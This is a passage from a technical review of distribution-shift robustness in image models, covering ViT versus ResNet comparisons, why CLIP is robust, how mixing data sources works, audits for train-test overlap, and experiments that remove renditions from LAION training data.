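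The size of the bias is harder to determine. ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k also fail on these images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared a ViT-B and a ResNet-101 with equal ordinary accuracy, and they scored 7.0% and 6.3%, so a large penalty on ResNets is unlikely in that comparison. The penalty may also shrink when a ResNet no longer closely resembles the model used as the filter. Changing the image settings alone raised BiT-R50x1 from 11.0% to 26.9%. Testing on a set filtered by a transformer's mistakes would show whether the ranking reverses. ImageNet-C avoids the problem because its images were not selected for model failures.

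### Results from 2025 and 2026

A 2025 comparison of 326 models by Hesse and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that transformers make better use of extra data. Transformers and convolutional networks had nearly equal robustness scores without ImageNet-21k, and only the transformers' average rose with it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. But the statistical evidence for the rise was weak, and ConvNeXt's gains show that individual convolutional networks can benefit a great deal.

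In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (October 2026), Bae, Yoo and colleagues instead try to predict robustness from a network's weights, without showing it any images. They examined 116 models of text, images, sound, proteins and other data, using the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. One of their statistics is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if the matrix responds to only one direction and 10 if it responds equally to ten.

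Bae and colleagues sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and training strategy, such as Swin networks trained with labels or ViTs trained on images and text. For each group, they selected the statistic that best predicted how much accuracy a model loses on OOD data. The rank correlation between the selected statistic and the accuracy loss had an average strength of 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ordering. It was 0.25 when they pooled all the models, 0.75 when they grouped them by architecture alone, and 0.48 when they grouped them by training strategy alone.

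The property of the weights that signals robustness differs between transformers and convolutional networks, and this is the finding most relevant to the dispute over transformers. Among ViTs and Swin networks, models whose weights looked more like random noise lost more accuracy, while convolutional networks lost less when their stable rank varied more from layer to layer. An explanation of robustness that holds for transformers may therefore not apply to convolutional networks.

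The evidence for image models is limited, though. The five vision groups have only five to eight members each, and the only OOD test used one kind of random noise from ImageNet-C at its strongest level. Bae and colleagues chose each group's statistic using the same results it was then used to predict, and a good fit by chance is more likely in smaller groups. They recorded some predictions in advance, but these were for models of brain signals, proteins and genomes. In three of the five vision groups, the number of parameters alone correlated more strongly with the loss of accuracy than the chosen statistic did, with larger models losing less.

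The grouping also does not control for training data. "Strategy" refers to the training objective, so the group of ViTs trained with labels contains both DeiTs trained on ImageNet-1k and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k. Differences within that group could come from the extra images. The study ranks models only within their groups, so it does not test whether transformers as a family are more robust than convolutional networks.

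## Is it the amount of data, its variety or the training method that matters?

Models trained on more data have usually also been trained on different data. ImageNet-21k, Facebook's Instagram photographs and CLIP's image-text pairs are all larger than ImageNet-1k, but they also differ from it in source, content and type of label. Several groups have tried to vary these properties one at a time, and found that more images of the same kind usually raise accuracy without raising effective robustness, and that the source of the images generally matters more than whether a model learns from captions or class labels.

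### More images of the same kind

Taori and colleagues shrank ImageNet-1k in two ways. They trained networks on random samples 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times smaller than the full set, the smallest with about 40 images per class. They also trained networks on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested them all on the 125 classes they had in common. Cutting the data changed accuracy, but the networks stayed on the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy, so their effective robustness did not change.

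A random sample can't show the effect of a new source of data, because it contains about the same mix of pictures as the full set. Removing classes changes which objects appear, but not where people found the photographs or how annotators checked them. Switching from ImageNet to Instagram changes the content, the style, the share of wrong labels and the range of classes together. Taori and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that size might start to matter only above the size of ImageNet. However, the ResNet-101 pre-trained on JFT-300M gained no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so size alone was evidently not enough for that model.

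A null result on ImageNet-V2 is also weak evidence about sketches or renditions. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six very different web sources, and the models all followed the same line on ImageNet-V2 but not on other tests.

### Captions and class labels on the same images

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in at least five ways that might make it robust: the number of training images, their source, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) needed images with both captions and class labels to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

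ImageNet-Captions pairs ImageNet images with text written by their photographers. An older ImageNet release listed the web addresses of 14.2 million images, many of them on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers kept the Flickr images that belong to the ImageNet-1k training set and retrieved their titles, descriptions and tags. After removing offensive text, they had 463,622 images, just over a third of the training set. The text contains the name of the correct class for 94% of them.

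They then trained one ResNet-50 on the images and texts with CLIP's method, and another on the images and class labels. The table includes classifiers trained on part of the set so readers can compare networks of similar ordinary accuracy.

| Training method | Share of ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr text | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
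| Classifier | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Classifier | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| CLIP, class names only | 100% | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

CLIP's ordinary accuracy of 31.5% is about halfway between those of the two smaller classifiers. A classifier with that accuracy should score about 25% on ImageNet-V2, 12% on renditions, 4% on sketches and 7% on ObjectNet. CLIP scored slightly below these figures on the first three tests and about two points higher on ObjectNet, so training with text did not make it generally more robust.

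In the last row, Fang and colleagues replaced the Flickr text with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP was then trained on the same information as the classifier, but still with the contrastive loss. It was 1.8 points more accurate than the classifier on ImageNet but less accurate on all four OOD tests. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images alone also showed little or no effective robustness. Changing the test prompts greatly affected accuracy, but it raised effective robustness no more than mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses could.

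Half a million captions may be too few for a network to benefit fully from language, so the team repeated the experiment with a text encoder that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million pairs. This raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but did not move the network above the line.

They also ran a larger test on the Flickr images of YFCC-15M, pre-training a ViT-B with SimCLR, which uses no text, then fine-tuning it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on 60% of ImageNet-Captions was more accurate on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged only 17.0% on the four OOD tests in the table.

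Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. They have good evidence that language and the contrastive loss explain little of it, because the main comparison used the same images. The evidence for diversity is more indirect, since the team did not measure it and YFCC differs from ImageNet in many other respects. Shi and colleagues later found that most of the apparent advantage of YFCC models disappears when the comparison includes an ordinary test made from YFCC images.

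A later experiment also qualifies the result on language. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of image styles. Both became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP stayed ahead throughout. They suggest that CLIP's richer captions may explain its lead. However, the two methods also used different optimizers and training lengths, so the captions may not explain the whole gap.

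### When captions help

Captions can still improve a network's features in ways that effective robustness does not measure. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, which is also contrastive but matches two distorted versions of one image instead of an image and its caption. They trained both on the same images, with the same ResNet-50 architecture and image distortions. They then froze the networks and trained a new final layer on each of twelve other datasets, including aircraft, flowers and food.

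The table shows average accuracy on those twelve datasets. COCO contains pictures of everyday scenes, captioned by paid annotators who had to describe the important parts of each picture. Conceptual Captions contains web images with filtered text, and the YFCC captions are unfiltered Flickr titles. BLIP is a model that writes captions for images.

| Pre-training images | SimCLR | CLIP, one original caption | CLIP, one BLIP caption | CLIP, five captions per image |
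|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 120,000 | 56.0% | 57.5% | not reported | 61.3% (annotators) |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 57.8% (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 54.8% | 58.8% (BLIP) |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 61.8% | not reported |

Santurkar and colleagues found that SimCLR scored about the same whichever set of images it was trained on, while CLIP's score depended heavily on the text. On 100,000 YFCC images, replacing the Flickr titles with BLIP captions raised CLIP's score by 20 points. People rarely describe what is visible in their photographs, and they use many words for the same object. CLIP can make up for this with more data. Captions became useful above roughly 50,000 images for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC.

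ImageNet-Captions, with 463,622 images and Flickr text, is just below the last of these thresholds. Its size may partly explain why CLIP was so much less accurate than the classifier in Fang and colleagues' experiment. This doesn't overturn their conclusion, because a less accurate model can still be on the line, and their YFCC experiment used 15 million images.

Captions also gave no robustness advantage in more recent comparisons that used the same images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one ViT-B with CLIP's method and another with DINO, an image-only method, on the same 10 million web images for the same number of epochs. With a new final layer on each frozen network, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. The captions did help with telling car models apart, where CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO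 scored 54.1%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the scale of the data determines robustness. Their figures support this for OOD accuracy but not for effective robustness. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, was 15.9 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than Liu and colleagues' small CLIP, but it was also 13.7 points more accurate on ImageNet. Given that ImageNet gain, the line that Recht and colleagues found would predict a gain of 15.2 points on ImageNet-V2. Liu and colleagues tested only ImageNet-V2 and a similar replication of CIFAR-10, so their results do not cover renditions or sketches.

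*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made the same kind of comparison with 2 billion web images. Networks with at least 5 billion parameters, trained without captions, matched or beat CLIP at answering questions about pictures, averaged over 16 tests. None of these tests measured OOD accuracy as defined here. Still, the result weakens Hesse and colleagues' suggestion that language explains why vision-language models outperform DINOv2, because much of the difference between CLIP and caption-free training disappeared when both used the same images.

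The training method can still matter in other ways. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on changes of increasing strength, such as snow or a cartoon style, a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with labels was more robust than one trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Self-supervised pre-training, which uses no labels, followed by fine-tuning gave a larger improvement with the same training data and network size. Hesse and colleagues also found that fine-tuned self-supervised models did better on most of their measures, but thought larger pre-training datasets were a likely reason. The *CNS-Bench* result makes it less likely that dataset size fully explains the advantage.

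### Mixing web sources

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether combining data sources works better than using any one of them, as it should if variety itself makes models robust. They trained CLIP models, all with a ResNet-50 image encoder, on data from Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), the discussion site Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock and Wikipedia, with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs per source. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on renditions.

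The next models were trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, keeping the total at 15 million. They followed a line between those of models trained on either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the 15-million mixture. On each test, the mixture was therefore less robust than the better source alone, even with twice the data.

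Nguyen and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model with two classes. Each dataset has a direction θ that separates the classes and a signal-to-noise ratio ρ². A linear classifier learns from n examples in d dimensions, and ξ measures the randomness that its training method adds. When n and d are large and grow in proportion, its accuracy on a test with direction θ₁ and ratio ρ₁² approaches

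Φ(cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁ · ρ · √(n/d) / ξ)

where θ and ρ belong to the training data, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If test 1 is the ordinary test and test 2 the shifted one, the slope of the line relating their transformed accuracies is

cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁)

Neither the number of examples nor the training method changes effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. More examples move a classifier up the line relating the two accuracies, but only a different training source can change the line's slope. This would explain why Taori and colleagues found no change in effective robustness when they trained on smaller subsets of ImageNet.

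When two sources are combined, θ becomes the average of their directions, weighted by the number of examples. Suppose the tests are equally noisy and the two training directions have equal length. Source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the ordinary test and 0.4 with the shifted test, so its slope is 0.5. Source B has a cosine of 0.6 with both tests, so its slope is 1. An equal mixture has a slope of (0.4 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.71. In this model, a mixture can never have a higher slope than the better source. Real networks are not linear and can learn different features from different sources, but the smooth change between YFCC and LAION fits the prediction well.

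Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing the best sources over collecting more data. Following that advice requires knowing the test in advance, since the best source for sketches was not the best for ObjectNet. A mixture of sources may be a reasonable compromise for a model that will be used on many kinds of images. A model trained on a mixture may also have higher OOD accuracy than one trained on the better source alone, if the additional data move it far enough up its line.

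Another complication is that LAION's makers filtered their web data with one of OpenAI's CLIP models, discarding pairs in which the text did not match the image well enough. In the simplified model, filtering data with a more robust classifier makes the classifier trained on that data more robust too. Some of the robustness of LAION models may therefore come from the CLIP model that selected their data.

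### Which kinds of variety matter?

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that quantity matters most. They pre-trained standard convolutional networks on different sets of images, then fine-tuned each on iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The out-of-distribution test used photographs from cameras in new places. Miller and colleagues had already found that pre-training on ImageNet raises effective robustness on this test.

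- **Number of images.** Fewer pre-training images gave less effective robustness. With 5,000 images, networks did about as well as without pre-training, but 25,000 already helped noticeably.
- **Number of classes.** With the total held at 60,000 images, four times as many classes worked no better than four times as many images per class.
- **Variety within classes.** Drawing each broad class from 4, 8 or 12 narrower ones made no difference.
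- **Subject.** Pre-training on ImageNet's object classes gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on its animal classes, although the final task was to recognise animals.
- **Detail of the labels.** Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly. Even five very broad classes were better than no pre-training.
- **Type of image.** At 150,000 images, ImageNet, the nature photographs of iNaturalist and realistic pictures from an image generator worked equally well. Computer-generated fractals helped much less.

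These results are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, who shrank the only training set their networks had. Ramanujan and colleagues shrank the pre-training set but kept the fine-tuning set, iWildCam, the same. A network with little pre-training learns almost everything from iWildCam, whereas one with more also keeps features from its pre-training data. Changing the amount of pre-training therefore also changes the balance between the two data sources, much as Nguyen and colleagues did by mixing YFCC and LAION.

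The benefit of more data also seems to level off. CLIP models pre-trained on 15 million to 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The findings on variety may hold only for new camera positions, because any large collection of photographs may include enough viewpoints to prepare a model for those.

The kind of variety that helps depends on the test, and for drawings, variety of style clearly matters. Kempf and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1% by adding paintings, clip art and other non-photographic images, but no sketches, to the training data while keeping the size of the dataset comparable.

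Two studies found similar trade-offs outside general image classification. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of vision-based driving, training under two sets of conditions instead of one raised accuracy from 60.6% to 70.1% in an unfamiliar urban setting, but lowered it by a few points in some settings the models had already handled well. Training on difficult conditions could also partly substitute for more data. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) examined chest X-rays, where a clinical expert considered the scanner the main source of variety. Adding images from a second scanner led the models to learn a shortcut. Most diversity measures based only on the images or their metadata also predicted accuracy poorly, so an evaluator can conclude little from a dataset being called "diverse" unless the term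 is defined.

### Comparing BiT-M, ResNeXt-WSL and CLIP

Comparing BiT-M (curated labels), ResNeXt-WSL (hashtags) and CLIP (captions) does not isolate the effect of label type, because the models' training images also differ. Instagram users choose what to photograph and share, while ImageNet's makers searched for pictures of particular objects. The range of classes differs too, and CLIP needs no training on ImageNet-1k before the test.

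On ImageNet-V2, ResNeXt-WSL is above the line and the BiT-M networks are below it. The difference could come from the Instagram photographs, their number, the choice of hashtags or the training recipe, so it does not show that hashtags are better than curated labels. SWSL's final network was trained on Instagram photographs with a teacher model's labels instead of hashtags, yet it gained about as much effective robustness as ResNeXt-WSL. The two networks differ in size and design, but their similar gains suggest that the photographs matter more than the form of the labels.

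A direct test would keep the images fixed and change only the labels, as Fang and colleagues did with ImageNet-Captions. For example, Facebook could train one network on a set of Instagram images with their hashtags and another on the same images with annotators' labels. A second experiment could change the source of the images while keeping the number of images, the classes and the rate of wrong labels constant. Outside researchers can do this with public collections such as YFCC and LAION, but not with the private images used to train ResNeXt-WSL and OpenAI's CLIP.

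## Do the training sets already contain the test images or their style?

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but did not identify which property of those images helps. One possibility is that the training set includes copies of the test images (sample contamination) or other images in the same style (domain contamination). Software can find copies by comparing pairs of images, but before anyone can search for a style, someone has to define what counts as that style.

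### The developers' own checks

For the Instagram models, Mahajan and colleagues used ResNet-50 features to find the 21 nearest training images for every test image, then inspected them all by eye. They found 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (0.30%) in the Instagram data, and between 0.12% and 0.41% of the images in three other test sets. Even if a model classified all 150 correctly only because it had memorized them, its ImageNet accuracy would be inflated by just 0.3 percentage points. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), which introduced a successor to these models, skipped the check because the earlier rates were so low, although it sampled its images differently.

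Kolesnikov and colleagues found far more overlap in the data for BiT, with near copies of 6,470 ImageNet test images in JFT-300M, 3,834 in ImageNet-21k and 879 in ImageNet-1k's own training set. Before training BiT-L, they deleted the matching images from JFT, fewer than 50,000 in all. In a separate experiment, they kept the duplicates in the training data and removed the matching images from the test set. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 87.9% with JFT, from 84.5% to 85.3% with ImageNet-21k and from 80.3% to 81.3% with ImageNet-1k. If memorizing the duplicates had inflated the original scores, removing them from the test should have lowered accuracy.

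Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, identified a likely reason for the rise. They found 789 ImageNet validation images that also occur in ImageNet's training set. Of these, 778 are labelled differently there, presumably because ImageNet's makers had already removed most duplicates within each class. Two ResNets classified only about 30% of those 778 correctly, compared with more than 80% of the whole validation set. Both classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly. Networks therefore remember copies, but a copy with a conflicting label lowers the score. A small change in the overall score can hide a strong effect on individual images.

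Google also removed duplicates from JFT-3B, the larger successor to JFT-300M. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that it deleted 927,000 images that were near copies of images in the training or test sets of the paper's benchmarks.

OpenAI measured the overlap instead of removing it, because nobody knows in advance which tests people will run on a model. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets, split each one into images with and without a close match in CLIP's training data, and compared CLIP's accuracy on the two parts. The median overlap was 2.2%. They estimated that the overlap inflated accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest estimated increase was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. They cautioned that they could not check how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images, and that the matched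 images may be easier or harder than the rest. For example, many of the matches in one video dataset were black frames between scenes.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls this analysis "not rigorous" for the second of these reasons. The paper's own search of YFCC100M, from which OpenAI drew part of CLIP's training set, found images similar to those in the robustness tests. The paper concludes that CLIP's scores on natural distribution shifts benefit from these images, but measuring how much they help requires training a model without them.

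The audit by Ramos and colleagues has the same limitation. They searched LAION-400M and found copies or near copies of 4.64% of ImageNet's test images. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 67.65% of the matched validation images correctly and 53.54% of the others. Only 2,281 of the 50,000 validation images had a match, so leaving them out lowered the overall score by 0.64 points. Memorization may not explain the whole gap between matched and unmatched images, because a picture that many websites copy may also be typical and easy to classify.

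Estimates of overlap depend heavily on the detector. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 1.78% of ImageNet validation images appear in JFT-300M, while the BiT team's count implies 13%. For LAION-400M and the same validation images, published estimates range from 0.14% to more than 4%, even though both searches used CLIP features and similar thresholds. Checking matches by eye helps remove false ones. For a recent image-text model, *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports that a dedicated copy detector flagged 1,195 candidate pairs, but the developers confirmed only 15 of the 25,417 test images as duplicates. Removing those 15 changed the model's scores by at most 0.02 points.

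The BiT and Instagram checks covered only ordinary test sets, with no sketches or renditions. A result from Radford and colleagues suggests why style might matter more than copies. CLIP scored 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, one of the easiest tests in machine learning, and a logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. They found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training data. They took this as a sign that CLIP has the same weakness as earlier networks and relies on a dataset so varied that every test will be familiar, which they called "a naive assumption".

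### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP without the images that most resemble the tests. To measure resemblance, they compared the vectors that an existing CLIP model computes for two images. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is the highest value that any training image reaches:

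s(t, D) = max over all x in D of cos(t, x)

By this measure, 97.9% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have a closer match in LAION-400M than in ImageNet's training set, as do 87.9% of those in ImageNet-R and 63.2% of those in ObjectNet, but only 16.8% of ImageNet's own validation images. LAION-400M also contains near duplicates of more of the sketches than ImageNet's training set does (3.1% versus 0.04%), but of fewer of the validation images (0.14% versus 2.67%).

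CLIP was also more accurate on test images that were more similar to a training image. Its accuracy was 69% on sketches with a near-copy in the training data, and 35% on sketches whose closest match had a similarity of only 0.38. This correlation doesn't show that the matches caused the higher accuracy, because typical sketches are probably both easier to classify and more common on the web.

The researchers therefore trained new models on LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of LAION-400M, after removing some of its images. Deleting the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch reduced accuracy on sketches much more than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the 100 million least similar images did almost no harm. Deleting the most similar images sometimes improved accuracy on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, so they were not simply the best images in the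 collection.

Cuts of this size remove far more than near copies, so the main experiment used a narrower one. The researchers define the similarity gap of a training set as the full list of its nearest-neighbour similarities, one for each test image. They then pruned LAION-200M until it had the same similarity gap as ImageNet:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded the similarity.
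2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to that test image than the recorded value.
3. They added ImageNet's training images to the rest, with captions made from the class names, so that the closest match was exactly as close as it is for a network trained on ImageNet.
4. They trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B from scratch on the result.

Suppose the ImageNet image most similar to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60 to it. Pruning removes a LAION image with a similarity of 0.61 to that sketch but can keep one with 0.59. The table shows accuracy after pruning against one test set or all six in the study.

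| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 43.99% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

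Removing the training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy of about 68% on ordinary images, should score roughly 14% on sketches. CLIP's lead over that level fell from about 36 points to about 30, so the closest matches accounted for only about 15% of the original lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity was one factor but not the main one, and that CLIP had learned more general features from a large and diverse dataset.

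Their evidence on sample contamination is strong. They also pruned LAION-200M against ImageNet's validation images, this time without adding ImageNet's training set, and accuracy on those images was 62.12% both before and after pruning. Most of the 14-point gap in the later audit of LAION is therefore probably due to easier images rather than memorization, though a single pair of training runs could miss a half-point effect.

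The broader conclusion about general features does not follow, because the procedure limits how close the nearest training image can be but not how many fairly close ones there are. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still contained 8.9 million images whose similarity to some test sketch was more than 90% of the permitted maximum, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Many of those 8.9 million could be sketches. The researchers acknowledged that removing the sketches closest to a test image of a dog would leave sketches of other animals. They wrote that testing on a truly unfamiliar style would require a classifier that could recognise the style, and they doubted that anyone could define its boundary fairly. For instance, they were unsure whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

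### Removing a whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). All five researchers from the pruning experiment took part, and the new results contradicted their earlier conclusion.

One author labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand. An image counted as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs and very realistic computer graphics do. It counted as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and logos. Images with elements of both or neither, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, counted as ambiguous. Two other authors relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

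The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and kept the best one for natural images and the best one for renditions, both based on CLIP. They set the thresholds so strictly that 98% of the validation images each classifier accepted belonged to its category. As a result, the classifiers recognised only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions. When tallying each dataset, the team counted all other images as ambiguous.

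At these strict settings, at least 7.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. With ordinary thresholds, the estimates are 13.9% and 1.2%. The 2023 dataset that the team had pruned against all six test sets still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or more than 11 million images. By these figures, the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. The CLIP model trained on this dataset was meant to have as little exposure to sketches as an ImageNet network, but its training data included millions of drawings, paintings and graphics.

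The team then used the classifiers to extract two training sets from LAION-200M: LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets too, because these also mixed natural images with renditions. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 86% were clear renditions, 2% were natural and 12% were ambiguous.

They trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M, so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison. For two more models, they replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images with renditions. The accuracies in the table are averages over cleaned test sets. The natural average covers five sets, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five parts of DomainNet, which has images of 345 classes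 of objects in several styles, such as clip art, paintings and quick line drawings.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural, 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

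When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, and its accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions above its original level and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. This control is important because a random sample of LAION also differs from LAION-Natural in other ways, especially in its many ambiguous images.

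Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained without renditions had about 40% of its counterpart's accuracy on most rendition tests, and about the same accuracy or better on natural images, so adding photographs alone did not close the gap. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on LAION-Natural also scored much closer to ImageNet-trained ResNets of equal ordinary accuracy than other CLIP models did.

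On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, by contrast, CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. Exposure to drawings therefore explains CLIP's strength on drawings but not its results on unusual photographs. Those results may still be partly due to viewpoints or backgrounds that appear in the training data, which this experiment did not vary.

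As a further check, the team trained ResNet-50s on about a million clearly natural ImageNet images and compared them with ResNet-50s trained on equally large random samples of the dataset. They found no significant difference on any of the tests. The few renditions in ImageNet evidently don't help models trained on it much, so those models are still a fair baseline for performance on an unfamiliar style.

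### Mixing photographs and renditions

The team also mixed the two clean datasets in different proportions. For each total number of images they tried, a mixture gave the best combined accuracy on natural images and renditions. The best ratio of renditions to natural images is unclear because the paper gives conflicting ranges, 1:3 to 1:1 in the text and 1:1 to 3:1 in a figure caption.

In a second series, they started with a fixed number of natural images and added increasing numbers of renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on natural images therefore helps a network classify renditions, and the 17.81% in the table, though low, is far above chance. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images. The renditions also slightly improved accuracy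 on natural images, with quickly diminishing returns.

These results may also explain the earlier pruning experiment. If a few million renditions are enough for good accuracy on drawings, deleting a quarter of LAION's renditions should lower that accuracy only slightly, as long as the rest still cover the style. The 5.4-point loss on sketches is consistent with this, but nobody has repeated the pruning on a dataset without renditions.

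### How far the result extends

Every CLIP model in the 2024 experiment used the same small Vision Transformer, ViT-B with 32-pixel patches. The authors argue that the result should hold for other networks and training methods, because Fang and colleagues found similar robustness whenever the training images were the same. Ordinary classifiers therefore probably depend on renditions too, but the size of the effect could differ, since CLIP outperformed them in the experiments by Kempf and colleagues.

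The largest training set had 57 million images, while OpenAI's CLIP used 400 million, about seven times as many. The gap hardly changed between 4 and 57 million images, so it is unlikely to vanish at 400 million. This extrapolation is less reliable for training sets of several billion images.

The strict thresholds left 64% of LAION-200M in the ambiguous category. Some of those images contain both a photograph and a drawing, and they could be especially useful for learning how the two relate. The paper predicts that such images would help considerably but does not test this. A comparison in the table suggests that the prediction may be right, because the model trained on the random sample, which had at most about 14% renditions, did almost as well as the one trained on 23% renditions. Either the ambiguous images helped, or the benefit of renditions had already begun to level off.

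Filtering by style can also change which objects appear. A class that people draw more often than they photograph would become rare in LAION-Natural, and a model trained on it might fail on that class because it had seen few examples in any style. The experiment did not control for this. It can't explain most of the gap, because accuracy on natural images would then have dropped too, but it may have contributed on some DomainNet classes. LAION-Natural also probably contains some renditions, since only 95% of the held-out LAION images that the classifier accepted as natural really were. A model that had never seen a rendition might therefore score below 17.81%.

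Renditions are also an unusually easy case, because people largely agree on what a drawing is. The researchers expect other distribution shifts to behave the same way, provided someone can label a small set of examples. Such labeling would be hard for ImageNet-A, whose images have little in common except that a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

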